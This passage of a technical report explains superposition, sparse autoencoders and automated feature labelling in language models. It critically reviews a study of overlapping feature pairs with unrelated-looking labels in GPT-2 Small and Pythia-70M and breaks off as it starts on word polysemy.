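# Whether Learned Features in Language Models Match Human-Readable Meaning

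## Features, shared neurons and kinds of association

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes that list on to the rest of the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these numbers represent. Most assume that they can split the numbers into many separate properties, such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this word belongs to a piece of mathematics". It is much less clear how those properties relate to the concepts people use, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats that relation as an open question. The links between properties are just as uncertain. Two properties may lie close together inside a model for a reason anyone would recognise,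 or for a reason nobody has found.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

The numbers that a layer produces for one token form an activation vector. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so a layer with two neurons produces a point on a plane and a layer with 512 neurons produces a point in a 512-dimensional space. Lengths and angles work the same way in both. A feature is a direction in such a space that the model learned to use. When a feature is active, its strength is the distance that the activation vector extends along that direction.

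The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models store concepts as directions. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads roughly to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, such as concepts that a model spreads over several interacting sets of directions.

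Some neurons seem to represent a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron doesn't seem to detect a property that cats and cars share. If it detected sleekness, for example, it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but when researchers ran tests of this kind, they found only cats and cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

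The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than the layer has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in very small networks. For example, a two-dimensional layer can store three features, A, B and C, using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a feature back, the network multiplies the activation vector by that feature's direction, number by number, adds up the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

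| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Readings for A, B, C | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes back perfectly, two come back at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the features are rarely active. If each is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of tokens, and a network may well tolerate such infrequent errors in order to represent a third feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that frequent or important features tend to get clean directions of their own, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with little loss.

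Neither neuron in the example represents a single feature. The first rises with A and falls with B and C, and the second rises with B and falls with C. Both are therefore polysemantic, and this can happen even if A, B and C have nothing in common. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

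### How researchers extract and label features

If a layer packs in more features than it has neurons, inspecting the neurons one by one will not recover them. Researchers usually turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature on the token, and b is a fixed offset. The SAE's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder stores the directions and adds them up, weighted by those strengths. Training penalises both the difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty drives most of the strengths to zero.

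Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these features fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Anyone studying single neurons would have missed this feature, because its direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

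The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, which affects the features the SAE learns. The SAE learned one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, when the dictionary had 512 entries, and three when it had 4,096. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. However, they found similar features in a second model trained from a different random start, which is evidence that the features are more than an accident of one run.

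Nothing in this training refers to meaning. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a person or another model has to supply the names afterwards, typically by examining the inputs on which a direction is most active. With dictionaries running to millions of entries, the work falls mostly to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for it:

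1. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired.
2. For each feature they showed 40 snippets of 32 tokens to a language model, with the active tokens highlighted, and asked for a short description. That description is the feature's label. One feature fired on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back", and its label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.
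3. They gave the label to a language model along with a mixture of other snippets and asked which of them would make the feature fire. The better the answers, the higher the label's score.

Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features in this set-up. Their quality depends heavily on the choice of snippets. If the labelling model sees only the snippets that activate the feature most strongly, it tends to write a precise description that misses much of what the feature responds to. If the snippets cover the whole range of strengths evenly, the description can become too vague to be useful.

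*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. Two language models from different developers each write labels and test the other's. Some of the non-matching snippets activate a feature with a similar direction, so a loose label is more likely to fail. Even a label that passes may be less trustworthy than it looks, for reasons involving spelling and untrained networks.

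### Sharing a neuron, overlapping and firing together

Writers on polysemantic neurons often conflate three ways two features can be connected, though each can occur without the other two. Two features share a neuron if both of their directions put substantial weight on it. Their interference is the overlap between their directions, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Each pair in the triangle above has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Co-activation means that both features are active on the same token, passage or document.

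Suppose one feature fires on Korean text and another on HTTP requests, and the two kinds of text never appear in the same document. Suppose also that the features' directions over two neurons are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so both features have large weights on both neurons. The products of the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, so the cosine similarity is zero. The features share neurons, but they don't interfere with each other or fire together.

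Strictly speaking, two features can't interfere without sharing a neuron, because their cosine similarity is a sum over neurons and at least one neuron has to contribute to it. In practice, researchers ignore small weights. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025), for example, connects a feature to a neuron only above a weight of 0.2. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, and another has 0.1 on 75 of them and −0.1 on the other 25. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, a large overlap, even though every weight is well below the threshold. If the two features also never appear in the same text, they interfere without co-activating and, by this threshold, without sharing a neuron.

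Co-activation without the other kinds of association is the easiest case to construct. A feature for doctors that uses only one neuron and a feature for hospitals that uses only a different neuron may constantly fire in the same passages, even though their directions are at right angles.

In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always occurred together settled at right angles when there was room, while features that never occurred together settled in opposite directions, since overlap does little harm between such features. Strong overlap in those networks could therefore be a sign that two features never occurred together in the data. Bricken and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the neuron that mixes non-English languages, which rarely appear together.

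Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the quantities in a single formula:

I = ρ × π × M

Here ρ is the overlap of the two directions, π is the proportion of inputs on which both features fire, and M is the average product of their strengths when they do. Costa and Tolooshams call the product of these three terms effective interference. Two pairs of features with an overlap of 0.5 both score 0.05 if one pair fires together on 10% of inputs with M equal to 1 and the other on 0.1% of inputs with M equal to 100. A pair with high overlap that never fires together scores zero, a case they describe as unrealized overlap.

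Whether two features count as co-occurring depends on the size of the window. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counted two features as co-occurring if both fired anywhere within the same block of 256 tokens. By that measure, the features for doctors and hospitals might co-occur constantly without ever firing on the same token, in which case the model would never add their directions together in one activation vector. A link that a study finds between overlap and co-activation may therefore not hold for other window sizes.

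In an SAE, the decoder holds a feature's direction, and the encoder determines when the feature fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature can therefore have the correct direction but almost never fire, a problem that comparing directions will not reveal.

### Four kinds of relation between concepts

Knowing what kinds of link people draw between things helps us judge whether they would recognise the links between a model's features. Psychologists have long distinguished two of these. A taxonomic relation holds between things of the same kind, such as dog and wolf. A thematic relation holds between things that play different parts in the same scene or event, such as dog and bone, or doctor and hospital. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with coffee, which is taxonomically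 related to beer, since both are drinks, and thematically related to a mug.

Taxonomic and thematic relations differ enough to need separate measures. Xiao and colleagues used 659 word pairs that people had rated for each relation. A score based on WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by kind, had a correlation of 0.62 with the taxonomic ratings and −0.37 with the thematic ones. Text embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words or sentences, did poorly on both. The OpenAI embeddings they tried had correlations of 0.35 and 0.18, respectively. This matters because researchers often use such embeddings to decide whether the labels of two features are related.

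A causal relation holds when one thing brings about another, as a virus causes a fever. Causation has a direction, but cosine similarity and co-activation are symmetric, so neither can be used to identify which feature represents the cause and which the effect. An affective relation holds when two things evoke the same feeling. Most people find both a cobra and a burglar threatening, for example, though they are different kinds of thing and rarely appear in the same scene.

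Many word pairs are hard to assign to a single kind of association. A knife and a wound belong to the same scene, and the knife causes the wound, so their relation is both thematic and causal. Grief and funerals share a scene and a feeling. Hot and cold occur in very similar contexts, but according to Xiao and colleagues their thematic relation is weak to moderate, because they do not play complementary parts in a shared scene. Appearing in the same texts is therefore evidence of a thematic relation, not proof. Causal links also tend to be grouped into broader categories. When Xiao and colleagues gathered candidate pairs from a database of everyday knowledge, "causes" was one of several types of association, alongside "used for" and "part of". Giving each pair a separate score for each relation, as they do for two of the four relations, seems better than assigning every pair to one category.

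The word "causal" has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. Interpretability researchers say that a feature has a causal effect when changing it changes the model's output. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic-script feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, held the feature at its maximum, and got text that fitted the label. These experiments show that the feature affects the output, but they don't test whether Arabic script causes anything in the world. Likewise, a virus feature that makes the word "fever" more likely has a causal effect on the output, but the model may have learned only that one word tends to follow the other.

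### What would count as a match

Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that they use the word for single neurons, directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and parts of a circuit (a group of components that together produce some behaviour), and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Some definitions also require features to be understandable to humans. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons. Barez and colleagues use the word for any representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, which is in tension with their remark that a concept need not have a natural human description.

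If features must be interpretable, they match human concepts by definition, and a direction that the model relies on but nobody can describe does not count as one. Elhage and colleagues considered such a definition and saw this problem. If AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on a chemical structure that chemists did not yet understand, it would be odd to deny that the structure was a feature. This report therefore defines a feature as any direction that the model learned to use, whether or not people can interpret it. Under this definition, an entry in an SAE's dictionary is only a candidate until an intervention shows that the model uses it.

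Features can also match human meaning to different degrees, and evidence for a weaker match is not automatically evidence for a stronger one. The weakest is that single features have readable labels, meaning descriptions good enough to predict where the feature will fire on new text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

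A stricter standard for a match is that features are also related to each other in ways people recognise. Good labels do not guarantee this, since a cat feature and a car feature may each have a good label and still overlap for no reason anyone can name.

The most demanding grade is that people can predict how features change the model's output, alone and in combination. Bricken and colleagues tested a limited version of this, using Anthropic's model Claude in place of a person. Claude used only a feature's label to judge whether the feature makes a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. A person can predict a feature's effects without a good description of when it fires. For example, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate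 it follow no simple pattern.

In a concept-first study, researchers start from human concepts, such as emotions or grammatical roles, and look for them in the model. They can show that a match exists, but they will not find features that match nothing on their list. In a feature-first study, researchers start from the model's features and check whether people can make sense of them. Bricken and colleagues found a feature this way for base64 strings that encode readable text, a distinction they had not thought to look for.

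## Overlapping but unrelated-looking feature pairs in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M

Some features have strongly overlapping directions but labels that seem unrelated. The overlap might be a side effect of fitting many features into a small space. The features might be related in a way that people would accept once someone pointed it out. Or the model might have learned a regularity that nobody has a name for. Gong and colleagues tested these possibilities most directly, using GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, language models with about 124 million and 70 million parameters. They collected several hundred thousand such pairs, asked two much larger language models whether the features in each pair were related, and checked whether acting on one feature moves a model's output towards the other.

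Gong and colleagues conclude that the overlaps are stable, that different models share them, and that most are opaque to human intuition. They presented the result at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, stating that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". Their data support some regularity, but are much weaker evidence about whether people could understand it.

### Choosing the pairs

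The researchers picked these two models because Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and feature labels, had SAEs for all the main components of every layer in both. Each SAE has a dictionary of 32,768 features. For two features in the same layer, the researchers computed the interference between their decoder directions and the similarity of their labels. GPT-4o-mini had written the labels, and an OpenAI embedding model turned each one into a vector, so that label similarity is also a cosine similarity. A pair then had to meet three conditions:

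1. Its interference is above 0.4.
2. Its label similarity is below 0.2.
3. The other model has a matching pair, meaning one whose labels are similar to this pair's labels (above 0.5) and whose directions also overlap.

In total, 459,229 pairs met all three.

The interference condition is strict, since 85.5% of all pairs in one layer of Pythia-70M have interference below 0.1. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 (one divided by the square root of 768), positive or negative. An overlap of 0.4 is about eleven times that and would almost never occur by chance, so it needs an explanation, though not necessarily one based on meaning. The condition also admits only positive overlaps, which excludes features with opposite directions, such as those in the toy networks that never occurred together.

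The label condition is much looser. In the same Pythia layer, 29.6% of all pairs have a label similarity below 0.2. A dictionary of 32,768 features contains about 537 million pairs, so if every feature were active, roughly 159 million pairs would meet this condition. The results of Xiao and colleagues also showed that embeddings are a rough guide to relatedness, so some pairs that people would readily connect may count as dissimilar here. To check whether the scores depend on the model that writes the labels, Gong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 relabel the features of one Pythia layer. The new label similarities closely tracked the old ones, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o-mini's wording drives the results, but the embeddings may still miss a shared scene or feeling.

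The third condition is meant to remove accidents of a single model, but it compares labels, not the texts on which the features fire. According to an analysis the researchers cite, unrelated concepts usually score between 0.05 and 0.30 with this embedding model, so a score of 0.5 indicates some resemblance but far from identical meaning. Broad labels, such as one about "quantitative information related to statistics and predictions", probably find matches easily. With hundreds of millions of candidates, some pairs will match by chance, and the researchers do not report how many weakly overlapping pairs would also have found a match.

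Some of the overlap may also come from the SAEs rather than the language models. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines SAEs that activate too many or too few features per token. These SAEs mix several underlying features into each direction, which makes the directions overlap more with one another. In toy experiments with known features, the average overlap was lowest when the SAE had the correct number of active features. Two SAEs with the same flaw could produce similar spurious overlaps in both models, and the third condition would not rule them out. Features also vary between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of SAEs that differed only in their random initialization, and found that the matches get worse on average as the dictionary grows. Gong and colleagues list this instability as a limitation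 of their work.

### The judges' answers

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini judged whether the two features in every pair were related and, if so, described the link in a few words. For each feature, they received the label and the five texts on which it fires most strongly, with the active tokens marked. Under the instructions, any semantic relationship counted, including priming (one word bringing another to mind), thematic relatedness and complementary roles. The instructions gave "boat" and "sand" as an example of a related pair, because both fit a beach, and numbers and animals as an example of an unrelated pair.

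| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 answered "related" | 10.8% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5-mini answered "related" | 28.7% | 18.4% | 26.8% |
| Both gave the same answer | 80.3% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Both answered "related" | 9.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| At least one answered "related" | 29.6% | 19.2% | 27.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise the 27.7%, but both judges called only 8.6% of pairs related, or about 39,000 pairs. This share follows from the other figures. The judges' "related" rates add up to 36.3%, which counts each disagreement once and each pair that both called related twice. Subtracting the 19.1% of pairs on which they disagreed and halving the result gives 8.6%.

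The two judges agreed on 80.9% of pairs, but both answered "unrelated" most of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. If they had answered independently at the same rates, they would have agreed on 0.095 × 0.268 + 0.905 × 0.732, or 68.8%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (80.9 − 68.8) / (100 − 68.8), or about 0.39, which is low for a measurement that so much of the argument depends on.

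When the two models disagreed, however, it was nearly always because GPT-5-mini answered "related" and DeepSeek-V3 did not. This happened for 18.2% of pairs, and the reverse for only 0.9%. GPT-5-mini also accepted about nine in ten of the pairs that DeepSeek-V3 accepted. The models seem to differ mainly in how strong a link they require, and less in which pairs they find most closely related. Given how often each answered "related", kappa could not have risen above about 0.45 even if every pair that DeepSeek-V3 accepted had been among GPT-5-mini's. The headline figure is therefore almost entirely GPT-5-mini's own rate, and a stricter standard like DeepSeek-V3's would bring it below 10%. The experiment doesn't show which standard is closer to what a person would accept. The researchers add that most of the links the judges found still seemed counterintuitive when they inspected them.

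The pooled figures mostly reflect Pythia-70M, which supplied about four in five of the pairs, judging by the rates in the table. The lower rates for GPT-2 Small count slightly against the idea of a shared structure. If each pair had a counterpart with much the same meaning in the other model, we might expect the judges to find links about equally often in both. The difference could be due to a few GPT-2 pairs that each match many Pythia pairs, or to loose matching.

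A more serious gap is that the researchers did not ask GPT-5-mini the same yes-or-no question about pairs with equally dissimilar labels but little overlap, so there is no base rate to compare with the 26.8%. If it would call 5% of those pairs related, strong overlap would go with a roughly fivefold increase, but if it would call 25% of them related, overlap would make almost no difference.

A smaller audit by Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, did include such a comparison. They took pairs with an overlap of at least 0.7 that fire mostly on different tokens, and asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol whether the two features were distinct subclasses of one category. The model judged each pair twice, once with the features in each order, without knowing which pairs overlapped. It judged that they were in 13.3% of the overlapping pairs and 3.3% of the controls. The model could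 also answer that there was too little evidence to assess both features, and this was the outcome for more than half the pairs in each group. The judges in the larger study had no such option, so their "unrelated" answers may include many pairs they couldn't interpret.

The yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish between kinds of link. Gong and colleagues collected a short description for every "related" answer, but they did not count how many links were thematic, causal or affective. The instructions mentioned neither causes nor shared feelings. Their example about emotions paired positive emotions with negative ones, which belong to the same category but are nearly the opposite of an affective match. A judge following these instructions might well miss the link between two features that share only a mood.

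### A comparison with matched pairs

In a further experiment, the researchers drew 3,800 pairs with interference above 0.4 and matched each with a control pair from the same layer with interference below 0.1. The label similarities of the two pairs had to be within 0.01 of each other for Pythia-70M and within 0.05 for GPT-2 Small, where close matches were scarcer. The researchers then gave GPT-5-mini both pairs in random order, with the label and top five texts for each feature, and asked it to pick the pair whose features were more closely related or answer "uncertain".

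It picked the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 65.8%). The interval's width is consistent with a total of 3,800 comparisons, so the calculation can have excluded few if any "uncertain" answers. If overlap had nothing to do with relatedness, it should have picked the overlapping pair at most half the time.

A simple model makes the size of the effect easier to judge. Suppose GPT-5-mini recognised a real link in some share of the comparisons, always picked the overlapping pair in those, and flipped a coin in the rest. To reach 64.3%, it would have needed to recognise a link in about 28.6% of the comparisons, since 0.286 + 0.714 / 2 = 0.643. In the other 71%, the overlap would have made no visible difference. The link is weak, but luck is a poor explanation for it given this many comparisons, and so is the similarity of the labels, which the researchers held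 almost constant.

This result is close to the 27.7% but does not confirm it. The pairs in this experiment had label similarities below 0.4, not 0.2, so some of the 3,800 may have had noticeably related labels. In the Pythia layer mentioned above, 89.6% of all pairs meet that looser condition. GPT-5-mini was also instructed to mark down opposite concepts, whereas the yes-or-no task had given positive and negative emotions as an example of a related pair. Because the model could read the marked tokens, it may sometimes have responded to shared spelling rather than shared meaning.

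The experiment can detect only links that a language model can recognise from labels and short texts. Its results are therefore evidence that overlapping features are related in readable ways a little more often than other features. GPT-5-mini could only have guessed at links that nobody can read, so the results are not evidence that such links exist.

### Eight example pairs

Gong and colleagues print eight pairs to illustrate the judges' answers.

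| One feature | The other feature | Link given by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prison and its effects on people and families | Statistics and predictions | Texts about prison often cite statistics |
| The word fragment "acher" | Researchers who study the minimum wage | The fragment is part of the surname Wascher |
| "Dear" as an expression of affection | The sacred | Both have deep personal or spiritual value |
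| Playing cards | Authors of economic studies | "Card" is also an author's surname |
| New Guinea | File formats and compression | None |
| The abbreviation "ob" | A ride-sharing company | None |
| Turbidity, the cloudiness of a liquid | Musicians and bands | None |
| Beethoven | Frustration or annoyance | None |

The prison pair is a fairly ordinary thematic link. The pair about affection and the sacred comes closest to an affective link, although DeepSeek-V3 described it in terms of what people value, not what they feel. The other two related pairs depend on spelling. Playing cards have nothing to do with labour economics, but a model that reads the token "Card" has to use context to work out which of the two is meant, and the overlap between the features might come from that ambiguity. Most people shown the word would see the connection at once, but most would probably deny that the two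 concepts are related. The judges' instructions allowed such pairs to count towards the 27.7%, which matters a good deal for what that figure means. None of the eight pairs has a causal link.

The New Guinea and file format features may belong with the playing cards example, because PNG is both a common abbreviation for Papua New Guinea and the name of an image format. If this is the reason for the overlap, both judges missed it. It is only a guess, and testing it would mean checking whether both features respond to those three letters. Anyone who already knows that two features overlap can usually come up with a reason, so a good explanation for one pair means little until we know how often people find equally good ones for pairs that do not overlap.

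The same caution applies to the Beethoven and frustration features. Both judges, which are capable language models, rated the pair unrelated. The researchers suggest, but do not test, that texts mentioning Beethoven may often express suffering or frustration because he went deaf and wrote celebrated works late in life. If so, the model has learned an association that many people would recognise but neither judge identified. However, the frustration feature's label also mentions annoyance, which fits this explanation less well.

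### Overlap without joint firing

The explanation for the Beethoven pair assumes that the two features appear in the same texts, but the study does not measure this. Costa and Tolooshams cite the study as an example of work that treats interference as cosine similarity alone. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) similarly objects to relying on decoder directions, because they do not show whether two features are active on the same tokens.

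Zhang and Wang measured how often overlapping features fire together. They compared pairs whose overlap was at least 0.7 to pairs from the same SAEs whose overlap was below 0.3.

| Where the two features fire | Overlap of at least 0.7 | Overlap below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| On largely separate tokens | 21.5% | 80.0% |
| On nearly the same tokens | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| One mostly within the other's tokens | 15.3% | 1.2% |
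| Partly on the same tokens | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Overlapping features fire together far more often than other features, so overlap is some evidence of joint firing. But in about a fifth of the strongly overlapping pairs, the features rarely fire together. That share is probably higher among the pairs in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, where the researchers used a threshold of 0.4 and looked for pairs with dissimilar labels.

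In an SAE for Pythia-160M, a larger relative of Pythia-70M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he" and "she". Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.76, but in a fresh set of texts they never fired on the same token. The features are still obviously related, since both represent third-person pronouns. They don't fire together because a single word is either singular or plural. An overlap can therefore be meaningful even when two features never fire together, but it doesn't show that the things they represent go together in the world.

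Features linked by theme or emotion often fire on different tokens, so checking only for shared tokens can miss the link. A feature for Beethoven would fire on the name and a feature for frustration on some other word, perhaps a few sentences later. Testing the biographical explanation would require counting the passages that activate both features and comparing that count with the number expected if the two were independent. If the count were no higher than expected, the explanation would be much less plausible.

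### Effects on the output, and on larger models

Gong and colleagues found that later layers don't fully keep two overlapping features apart. In both small models, acting on one feature made words that fit its partner more likely, and the shift tended to grow with the overlap. This was still true after they accounted for differences in label similarity. The effect was far weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia-70M.

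The geometry partly guarantees that these overlaps affect the output. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation vector ten units along one also moves it five units along the other. Those five units will affect the later layers in much the same way whether the overlap reflects a shared meaning, a shared spelling or an accident of training. The experiments show that the overlaps have causal effects on the output, as interpretability researchers use the term, but they can't show that the two concepts are related.

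The researchers also looked at single neurons and found that the sharing is very uneven. In each layer, fewer than 5% of neurons have strong connections to the researchers' groups of similar features. Over a third of these connect to only one or two groups, but a few connect to more than 500. Neurons with more connections tend to influence the output more. Strengthening the few with the most connections changes the output a great deal, but switching them off has less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections.

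The transfer to other models is harder to explain by geometry alone. The researchers tested whether overlapping features from the two small models predict effects in three much larger ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B). They recorded how often words of eight types, such as place names, entered the larger model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table shows the success rate for interventions based on strongly overlapping features minus the rate for random ones, in percentage points.

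| Type of word | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | +1.9 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +0.9 | −4.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | −5.5 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | −3.3 | +2.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | −1.3 | −3.4 | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotions | +5.5 | +3.1 | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | −3.9 | −1.4 | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
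| Time | +4.0 | +10.1 | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

In the three larger models, the average gain is about 1.5 percentage points over random success rates of 7% to 42%. Of the 24 differences, 20 are positive and 15 are statistically significant, which is more than we would expect if the small models' overlaps were irrelevant to the larger ones. Strongly overlapping features also did better than moderately overlapping ones in 18 of the 24 cases. So some effect carries over to the larger models, but it is small, and there is little sign of it for colours or for words about time, such as days, months and seasons.

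The overlapping features came from GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, so the effect should be clearest in those models, yet 7 of the 16 differences are negative, and the average for Pythia-70M is slightly below zero. The measure also gives odd results in Gemma 2, where interventions based directly on places did no better than random ones at producing place names (10.2% against 10.7%), and interventions based directly on animals did much worse than random ones at producing animal words (26.1% against 38.5%). If intervening on the target concept itself doesn't reliably raise the score, a difference of one or two points for an overlapping concept is hard to interpret.

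Gong and colleagues present places, numbers and science as the types that generalise well and put the other five in an appendix as types that don't. They made this division after seeing the results, and it isn't very sharp, since animals show a significant gain in all three larger models and science does not. They report much higher success, above 95% for places, names and emotions, with another kind of intervention whose strength they tuned case by case. But they give no random comparison for that figure, and in the small models its effect hardly depended on how much the features overlapped. The high success rate may reflect how easily a model's output can shift more than which features belong together.

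A few odd combinations also recur across models. In all five, place names overlap with programming-language data types. Medicine and cell biology overlap with punctuation and formatting in four, and numbers overlap with emotional expressions in three. These are the most striking cases of shared structure that is hard to explain, but the search for them began with the tests that had worked best, so they can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. SAEs give each feature's location in the two small models, while in the larger models it had to be estimated from patterns of activity.

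### From selected pairs to features in general

The 27.7% is a share of the overlapping pairs that Gong and colleagues selected for having dissimilar labels. It is not a share of all overlapping pairs, and it does not measure how much of a model's structure people can understand. Zhang and Wang examined 95,206 pairs from 136 SAEs, some of them for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M, and found that features with more similar directions tend to have more similar labels. The rank correlation was 0.42, and it was positive in 130 of the 136 SAEs. Overlapping features therefore usually have somewhat related meanings, and the pairs Gong and colleagues selected are exceptions to this pattern.

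In the Pythia layer described earlier, 29.6% of all pairs have label similarities below 0.2. If overlap and label similarity rise together there too, the share among strongly overlapping pairs should be no higher. For a rough calculation, suppose it is 30%, and that 27.7% of those pairs have a recognisable link. The linked pairs would then make up about 8% of all strongly overlapping pairs. The judges did not assess the 70% with more similar labels, so the overall share with a recognisable link could be anywhere from 8% to 78%.

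Inferring a hidden link from the judges' failure to recognise one is also questionable. In their abstract, Gong and colleagues describe the models' shared organisation as "only weakly aligned with intuition". In their conference presentation, they suggest that many meaningful structures in language models remain implicit and are hard to put into words. But if most of these overlaps had no meaning, the judges would also have called most of them unrelated. Favouring hidden meaning therefore requires independent evidence that the unexplained pairs are more than noise. Their recurrence in two models is such evidence, though it is limited by the loose matching and the possible flaws in the SAEs. The gains in larger models are also evidence, but the researchers did not separate the pairs that the judges could explain from those they could not. If the explained pairs, including those that share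 a spelling, produced most of the transfer, little of it would be left for a hidden structure to explain.

Finally, no people judged any of the pairs. Gong and colleagues write that fewer than 30% of the shared overlaps correspond to relations "readily intelligible to humans", but the figure comes from two language models reading labels written by a third. People might find fewer relations than GPT-5-mini, which accepted some very weak connections. But the Beethoven and New Guinea pairs suggest that people might find more, a possibility the researchers raise and leave to future human studies. Anyone who runs such a study will first have to reconstruct the pairs, because the researchers released their code but withheld the list of shared overlaps so that the weaknesses they describe would be harder to exploit.

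## Whether readable labels can be trusted: shared spellings and untrained networks

The two language models judged Gong and colleagues' feature pairs using only each feature's label and five short texts. A wrong label could have made two related features look unrelated, and five texts that share a word could have made a feature seem to have a topic. Experiments with ambiguous words and untrained networks show how such mistakes arise.

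### One spelling, several meanings

A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may only be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between a model's representations comes from spelling and how much from meaning. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which human annotators marked the sense of each word. Every chosen word had at least two clearly different senses. They then paired sentences in four ways, as in this example:

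| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (river) and "bank" (river) | "bank" (river) and "bank" (loans) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (river) and "shore" | "bank" (river) and "violin" |

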